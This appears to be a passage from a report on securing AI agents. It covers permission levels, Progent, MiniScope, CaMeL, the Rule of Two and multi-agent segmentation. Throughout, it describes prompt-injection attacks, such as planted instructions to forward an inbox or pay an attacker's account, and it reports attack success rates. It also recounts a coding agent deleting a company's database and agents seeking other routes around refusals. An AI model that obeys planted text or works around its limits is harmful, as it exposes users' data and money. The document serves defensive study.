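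Microsoft also describes how permissions grow. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because its first job only involves reading. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and adds more access than the fix requires. Nobody narrows the role once the work is running. An agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code may also look harmless to someone who reviews each connection separately.

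Some of this advice fits the earlier cases. Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling an agent and replacing its credentials. Cline deleted the wrong token after a researcher's warning, and a rehearsal might have revealed which token its release system used. Regular reviews might have caught the credential that Klue created for a test and forgot. Microsoft sells identity software and gives no figures on how much its recommendations reduce harm, but most of them apply whichever supplier a company uses.

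### Five levels of permission

A login system can issue a good token and still leave many decisions to the agent. Surapani and colleagues argue that software outside the model should therefore check each call just before it runs. They divide least privilege into five levels, which the shop could apply as follows:

| Level | What the company limits | Refunding order 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which tools the agent can see | Order lookup and refunds, but not address changes |
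| Call | Whether this step needs the tool | No refund until a lookup shows that the customer paid |
| Argument | The details of the call | Order 4417, at most $60, to the original card |
| Data | How much of the result the model receives | The price and payment status, but not the home address |
| Delegation | What a helper agent may do | A helper that checks the delivery can't make refunds |

Many developers limit only which tools an agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common software for building agents. The audited products could restrict tools in this way, but by default they didn't check whether each call was authorised. An agent with a refund tool could therefore refund any order that the tool's credential covered.

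It also matters where the check runs. A check close to the agent has access to the worker's request about order 4417, but the agent may be able to bypass the check by using a command line. The payment service can reject any call that reaches it, but usually has little information about the request that led to the call. Surapani and colleagues suggest checking in several places. The shop might check the order number in software close to the agent and enforce the $500 limit at the payment service, so that a mistake in the first check can't lead to an unlimited refund.

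### How Progent checks a call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that works mainly at the level of arguments. It sits between an agent and its tools and compares each call with a list of rules. A rule for the refund, in simplified form, might be:

```
allow refund_order
when order_id == 4417 and amount <= 60
```

Progent would block a $70 refund, a refund for order 4418 and any call to a tool that has no rule. It would then return an error so the agent could try something else. Rules can also forbid particular calls, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. Progent checks calls against the rules without using a language model, so the same call always gets the same result under the same rules.

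Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice sent by email:

1. At first the rules allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading email, looking up Slack details and posting there. These add permissions, so they need approval.
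3. The agent looks up the right Slack account. The model limits posts to that account, and Progent accepts this change automatically because it only removes permissions.
4. The agent reads the messages. One contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt. If the planted text also persuades the model to propose such a rule, that is a new permission and needs approval.
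5. The agent posts the summary.

Progent checks whether a change to the rules adds permissions by using a solver, a program that tests whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones don't. If such a call exists, the change is an expansion, even if it also removes some permissions. Otherwise, it is a narrowing. For example, lowering the refund limit from $60 to $40 is a narrowing, but raising it to $80 is an expansion because a refund of $70 would now be allowed.

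Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second set of tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both sets, agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded much less often even without Progent, which reduced the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

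In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore measures how well the model wrote the rules. The rate was 2.5% when the initial rules stayed fixed. It was zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only tool calls the task requires, such as one that persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. It also doesn't check what the agent writes to its user, and its rules don't apply to built-in tools that don't pass through it.

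### Other ways to set the limits

Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, which first checks what an agent's tools really do and then shows the agent only those suitable for each step. The check would help if a tool's description were wrong or incomplete. Crane had been similarly mistaken about what PocketOS's token could do.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes covering an agent's plan, rather than letting the language model choose them, and prompts the user to approve any new ones. The system added 1–6% to task time. When the researchers had language models choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%.

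MiniScope can't be more precise than the scopes a service offers. If one scope covers all refunds, MiniScope won't stop the agent from refunding the wrong order. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions that is enough for a task. For example, an agent might be able to make a refund with permission to manage either orders or payments, where neither permission includes the other. Someone then has to decide which is more dangerous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope settles such choices by assigning weights to the options, with no discussion of whether the answer is unique.

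PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, has the services check the agent's calls. Suppose a user asks to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Each bank receives the request and works out which calls to expect. Citi returns a balance of $400 with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter it. Chase then accepts a payment of $100 to Citi and refuses one of $101.

PAuth allowed all 100 honest tasks in its test and blocked all 634 calls that the researchers had altered to depart from those tasks. But the banks would have to adopt the system and run language models to interpret requests. Sharma and colleagues also assume that the user has checked the request carefully and that it has only one meaning.

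The elastic proposal from Parkinson and colleagues gives an agent a budget for extra permissions. The agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. More powerful permissions use more of the budget. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. Permissions also use more of the budget as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as being able to read strangers' text, hold private data and send messages out in the same session. When the budget runs out, the agent loses its extra permissions.

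The agent can see how much of the budget each tool uses, so it could choose a tool that uses less or give back a permission it no longer needs. The earlier experiments with privilege labels suggest that some models would respond to this information. Separate software enforces the budget, so enforcement doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. Parkinson and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the whole scheme works.

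### Loose requests and misled models

All these systems have to determine what the user wants. If the worker types "sort out the kettle order", she might mean a refund, a replacement or a discount. Allowing all three permits too much, but allowing only one may exclude the one she meant. Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, since OAuth grants too much even when the request is exact. That is true, but a permission derived from a request can't be more precise than the request. They more usefully suggest that the agent restate the task, say as a $60 refund for order 4417 to the original card, and that the worker confirm it once.

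This works less well when the agent discovers the task as it goes. Alice's to-do list was in an email the agent hadn't read yet, so a precise confirmation at the start was impossible.

A model that writes permissions can also be misled by the text it reads. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on this ground, describing its defence as dependent on a model to filter out malicious instructions. Progent compares old and new rules, which is a good answer to the criticism if someone reviews the expansions, but the criticism still applies if they are approved automatically.

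*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a different approach for coding agents. A model predicts what the task will need before it sees any code or tool results, and software turns the prediction into an upper limit on the agent's authority. The agent can give its helpers parts of this authority but can't exceed the limit. Iyer and Babu's method hides risky tools until a trusted step approves them, and it also depends on keeping outsiders' text away from the approval. In their tests, the protection collapsed when planted text could forge the approval.

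These designs also have to trust the user's request. If the worker pastes a customer's complaint into her request, the model sets permissions partly from text the customer wrote. The shop could reduce this risk by having her enter the order number in a separate field and treating the complaint as outside text.

### Blocked work and tired approvers

Narrow permissions will sometimes stop legitimate work. For example, the customer may have bought two kettles in separate orders, so the agent needs to refund both. According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), narrow tokens also complicate workflows, make agents less independent and require systems to manage them. People may respond by granting far too much access. Microsoft warns about teams that give an agent an administrator's role to get a trial working and never remove it.

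The usual reply is to make it easy to extend the agent's permissions slightly. The agent could request permission to refund the second order, valid for five minutes, without getting access to all orders. Precise rules can also block fewer legitimate actions than crude ones. In the AgentDojo tests, a defence that removed whole tools before the task began did worse than Progent on both security and completed tasks, because it couldn't allow a tool for one purpose and forbid it for another.

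But an agent may react to a refusal by looking for another way to complete its task, as PocketOS's agent did. If the shop leaves an administrator's key on the same machine, stricter rules on the refund tool could make the agent more likely to find it. The shop therefore has to remove spare credentials before it tightens the rules.

Extensions lead to approval requests, which people tire of reading. Zhu and colleagues found that some products asked the user to approve every call, some asked only about risky actions, and some asked once, when the user connected a service. Asking about every call gives the most control in theory but often tires users. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

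A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests, because most are probably legitimate. It would be more useful to know how many harmful requests they approve. Still, somebody who has approved 93 of the last 100 requests has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

Better systems can send users fewer approval requests, but perhaps still too many. In Progent's tests, only 6% of changes to the rules needed approval. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation 18–60% of the time, depending on the user. At MiniScope's rates, a worker who gives an agent 200 tasks a day might see 36 to 120 requests.

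Surapani and colleagues recommend that a permission request show the action, its details and the material that led to it, and let the user narrow the permission as well as accept or refuse it. If the request says only "Allow the payments tool?", the worker has almost nothing to judge. She would have a reason to stop if it showed a $480 refund to a new card and noted that the card number came from a customer's message. The shop could let the agent make small refunds to the original card without asking, so that she can focus on requests like that one.

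## Segmentation inside and between agents

A narrow token limits what an agent can do in one service, but it doesn't control where the agent takes information from that service. Suppose an online shop keeps its customer records with one company and its website with another. The two services hold no credentials for each other, so a thief who gets into the website can't use that access to reach the records. The shop then gives one agent access to both. The agent can now copy a customer's address from the records onto the website, using a valid token for each service, so both would normally accept its requests.

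The shop's firewall is little help because it permits both connections and can't detect that one is sending out data that came in through the other. The two services are linked through the agent's session, a stretch of work in which earlier text stays in the model's context, so anything the model reads can affect what it does later in the session. A session and the tools available in it are therefore the closest thing an agent has to a network zone, and segmenting an agent means deciding which tools may share a session.

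### Counting paths

A source is text or data that an agent reads. A sink is an action with effects outside the agent, such as sending an email or making a payment. An agent can carry something from any of its sources to any of its sinks, so the number of possible paths is the number of sources multiplied by the number of sinks.

Suppose the shop's agent has four sources (customers' emails, product reviews, order records and staff files) and three sinks (sending email, issuing refunds and posting on the website). That makes 4 × 3 = 12 paths from a source to a sink. The shop could instead split the work between two agents that can't pass data to each other. If one has two sources and one sink and the other has two sources and two sinks, there are (2 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 6 paths.

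The shop can get to six in more than one way:

| Division | Agent | Sources | Sinks | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By department | Customer service | Customers' emails, order records | Email, refunds | 4 |
| By department | Website | Product reviews, staff files | Posting | 2 |
| By who wrote the text | Outside text | Customers' emails, product reviews | Posting | 2 |
| By who wrote the text | Internal records | Order records, staff files | Email, refunds | 4 |

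Most companies would probably divide the work among agents by department. A hidden instruction in a customer's email could then make the customer service agent send out other people's orders, and one in a review could make the website agent publish staff files. If the agent that reads strangers' text has no access to private data, it can't leak any. It could still post something embarrassing, and it can't tell customers where their parcels are. The count of possible paths doesn't distinguish between these arrangements, because it ignores how likely or harmful each path is.

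### Rules about dangerous combinations

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three things that an agent shouldn't combine: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an outsider can plant an instruction that makes it send the private data to them. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft. Both agents in the shop's division by department have all three, and neither agent in the other division does.

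An agent's ability to send data out is easy to overlook. An agent that can load an image from the web can put stolen text into the address it requests, and whoever runs that website can read it. A link can leak text the same way when the user clicks it. Companies have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the outgoing route. But the Model Context Protocol encourages users to combine tools from different makers, and no maker can block a route that exists only because the user combined them.

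Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to other kinds of harm. It says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or its actions must be reliably checked in some other way. In Meta's example, the developers of an email assistant could let it read mail only from trusted senders (B and C), run it without real data (A and C), or let it write freely only to trusted recipients and require a person to approve drafts to anyone else (A and B). An agent can also change pairs during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

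Meta's Instagram support assistant, which attackers misused about six months later, seems to have had all three properties, so under the rule it needed a reliable check. According to Meta, the failure was in that check.

The rule also allows some dangerous agents. PocketOS's coding agent apparently read no outsider's text, so it had only B and C, and it still deleted the company's database. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and should supplement least privilege, not replace it. Trusted senders are another weak point, because an attacker who takes over a colleague's account can write to the agent from a trusted address.

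### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Both rules apply to a whole session. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds barriers inside a single agent so that it can read untrusted text and still act. It develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, which uses one model to plan and call tools and another, without tools, to read untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, takes the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

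1. The planning model receives the request and writes a short program. The program fetches the latest email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder there. The model writes all of this before anything has opened the email.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it. The planning model never receives the contents.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return something in the form of an email address.
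4. The interpreter records that this address came from the email.
5. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for sending email. If the address is one the user trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the software can ask the user.

Suppose a stranger wrote the email and hid an instruction in it to forward the whole inbox. The reading model cannot forward mail, and the program has no step that does. The stranger could instead write that Bob has a new address. The reading model might return that address, and the program would use it, because the plan includes getting an address from the email. Willison's 2023 design had no defence against this. CaMeL can catch it in step 5 because it tracks where the address came from.

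*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the interpreter tags each value with its sources and who may read it. Each rule is a small piece of code that takes a proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A rule could therefore stop the agent from sending a salary file to anyone not on the file's list of readers.

CaMeL's rules can take into account where a value came from, which Progent can't do. Progent checks the details of a call against a list, so if the list allows refunds for order 4417, it allows them whether the number came from the support worker or from a customer's email.

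Someone has to write those rules and keep them up to date. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this. He has worked in application security for two decades and admits he still does not fully understand Amazon's permissions system.

### What the protection costs

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that is also the usual test for defences like CaMeL. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals across four settings: office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 949 cases. Researchers usually report how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

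Assessments of CaMeL agree on its security but differ sharply on its effect on task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that it eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded when CaMeL ran on GPT-4o-mini, but that the agent completed only 29.97% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL also processed 6.09 million tokens, compared with 2.60 million for Progent. The choice of model probably explains much of the disagreement. CaMeL's planner must write a working program before seeing any of the data, which is hard for a small model from 2024.

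Later systems in 2026 also completed fewer tasks because of their security measures. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent that likewise plans first, then checks the whole plan before running any of it. No AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but turning on the checks cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the checks rejected plans that used outside data in a sensitive action. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a smaller loss of 8.6 percentage points from its limits on agents, with a simulated person approving some of the blocked actions.

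Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defences. An unprotected agent completes more tasks in a test, but in real use a careful company would have a person approve its important actions. They therefore counted how many tasks an agent could complete with no approvals at all. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the results were:

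| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| No tracking, approval for every important action | 24.3% |
| Basic tracking of trusted and untrusted data | 35.5% |
| FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system that hides untrusted data from the planner | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA, their own system | 59.1% |

In these systems, anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Read permissions combine in a similar way. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. PRUDENTIA differs from FIDES mainly in telling the planning model the rules, so it can look for a plan that follows them.

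This is a fair way to count the benefit for a company that checks its agents' actions. It means less for a company whose employees have already clicked "Always Allow", because they would notice only the tasks that the defence blocked.

AgentDojo's attacks are also too easy to show how secure a defence is, because they are fixed pieces of text and a defence can pass by recognising their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to keep rewriting the planted text based on which versions worked. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed. Of the five defences that had done well against the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent still kept the success rate close to zero. Limits on what an agent may do tend to work better than filters against rewritten attacks, because they don't have to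 recognise the attack.

### When one agent instructs another

Dividing work between agents removes paths only if the agents can't pass data to each other, but companies often want agents to share data. In a common arrangement, one agent receives the user's request and hands parts of it to specialists. Two agents that each satisfy the Rule of Two can then together have all three properties.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether protecting each agent is enough. They ran CaMeL on three agents: a coordinator, one that could search a database, and one that could send emails and Slack messages. A user asked the agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

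The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text as data, and it didn't change their plans. The coordinator then wrote a message that included the summary and asked the third agent to send it to Julie. CaMeL treats all input from an agent's user as trusted, and the third agent's user was the coordinator. The third agent's planning model therefore treated the planted instruction as part of a legitimate request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

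The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The interpreter blocks the call if any part of the instruction came from a tool. The data carries its tags, and the receiving agent's planner can use it without reading it. In this example, the planner would receive an instruction to send the supplied text to Julie but would never see the text.

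They then adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran all 949 cases on five models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

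When CaMeL was applied to individual agents, every attack that got past it did so by crossing from one agent to another, as the planted text did in the job applicants' case. These are the strongest results of 2026 for this kind of defence, though one of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped create CaMeL.

Task completion fell less for stronger models. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models in the test, CaMeL reduced it by an average of 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by less than one more.

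GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that companies can skip the barriers and buy a better model, because the benchmark may lack attacks strong enough to fool GPT-5.5. In a large public contest that *Bounded Agents* cites, people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

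### Permissions that combine across a company

Agents that weren't designed to work together can also affect each other if one writes to a queue, shared folder or ticket that another reads. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to search a whole company for such combinations before they cause trouble.

The method starts from a chart of the company's systems, arranged by division and department. The distance between two systems depends on the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit is *D* levels below the top of the chart, the distance is 2^−(2*D*+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on how sensitive the systems are. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering both belong to Operations, one level down, so two very sensitive systems, one in each department, are 1/8 × 1.75, or about 0.22, apart. For a system in Operations and one in the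 legal department, the smallest shared unit is the whole company, so the distance is 1/2 × 1.75, or about 0.88.

An agent counts as able to influence another if it can write something the other reads or exchange messages with it, and if their permissions span a distance above a threshold the company chooses. Parisel then adds up what each agent can do itself and what it could do through the agents it can influence, directly or through others. A company passes the test if none of these totals spans too great a distance, it has approved every link, and no pair of agents forms a dangerous combination.

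In one of the example's dangerous combinations, one agent requests the release of a restricted item, and another decides whether to release it after reading evidence the first agent wrote. Each agent has a span of about 0.22, well within the example's limit of 0.5. Someone reviewing their permissions one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the first agent is supposed to supply evidence and the second is supposed to make decisions. But a requesting agent that has been misled, or that pursues its task too aggressively, could in effect approve its own request. Companies have long kept employees from approving their own expenses for the same reason.

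Parisel argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents because it is applied to each party's permissions separately. Many reviews do work this way in practice, though Saltzer and Schroeder already worried about people who could change the list of those with access. Parisel's more original point is that an agent can extend its reach just by writing something that a more powerful agent will read, without ever holding that agent's credential. A thief with a vendor's login, by contrast, extends his reach by finding another credential.

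So far this is a theory with an invented example, and nobody has shown that it would find real attacks without raising many false alarms. It treats every message channel as two-way, which is cautious but could produce many links. It also doesn't account for what an action does. The distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero because both involve the same system, so the measure would miss the danger of an agent that can delete a database it should only be able to read. The company also has to supply an accurate chart and update it as teams add agents.

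### Tasks and connections that defeat separation

In some tasks, outside text has to influence the agent's decisions. If an agent must follow a to-do list that Alice emailed, a planner can't write the whole program before the email is opened. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, which favors systems like CaMeL. They wrote 60 harder tasks that all require it. Each also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that says to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks. Progent also did much worse, because it is hard to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools.

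A planner that tries to allow for everything that might happen soon produces long plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where an unexpected window can appear at any time. Plans there averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches (points where the program chooses between different steps), compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo.

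PRUDENTIA handles such tasks by letting the user vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once, and the agent then treats it as trusted instead of asking about each job. But if the user overlooks a planted eleventh job, the agent will trust that one too. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the text determine what the agent does. Users most need to read the text carefully when they make such requests, but they probably make them to avoid reading it.

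Data can also do harm without containing any instructions. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice with an attacker's bank account on it. An agent that follows the user's plan perfectly will pay the attacker. CaMeL can detect that the account number came from an outside document, but the number on every legitimate invoice does too. If the agent asks the user each time, she sees an unfamiliar number and has no way to judge it. A safer agent would take only the supplier's name and the amount from the invoice and look up the account in a list that the company maintains, though a false amount could still get through.

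Outside text can influence an action even if none of it appears in the action. Suppose a program pays a supplier if an email confirms that the goods have arrived. The amount and the account come from the company's own records, but whoever wrote the email decides whether the payment happens. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't rule it out, because the payment was already in the plan. They also acknowledge another team's finding that CaMeL's tracking can miss some connections of this sort.

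Memory can link tasks that a company runs in separate sessions. In the same example from Girrens and Wang, the user asks the agent on Monday to find the invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. Tuesday's session contains no outside document, so it would seem to satisfy the Rule of Two, but the attacker's account number is already in the agent's notes. SPA stores each note with its original tags and lets later planners read only a description of it. In a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row, these checks kept successful attacks to 0.2%, but the agent completed 35.3% of tasks, compared with 62.5% without them.

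Few tests examine such long routes. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete record of where an agent's information came from and how it was used. A company that combines memory, several agents and tools from different makers therefore can't rely on published scores to assess the combination.

These defences also depend on the tools being trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues exclude attacks that plant the instruction in a tool's own description, and so does CaMeL. An intruder who broke into a tool supplier, as thieves broke into Salesloft, could change such a description for every customer at once. SPA has an optional mode in which the planner works out what kind of tool it needs from the user's request alone, and other software then looks for a match among the installed tools, but it often fails to find one.

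Separate agents can still be connected through shared storage, as Cline's issue-sorting agent was to its release job, or through stray credentials like the token at PocketOS. If the shop runs both agents on one machine, and the agent that reads customers' emails has a command line, a planted instruction could lead that agent to the other's token. The email agent could then read the order records directly, which would bring the six paths back to twelve. The firewall in front of the cash registers failed in the same way when one administrator password worked on both sides. To keep the agents apart, the shop has to give each its own machine or isolated environment, its own storage and its own credentials, and make sure neither can read the other's.
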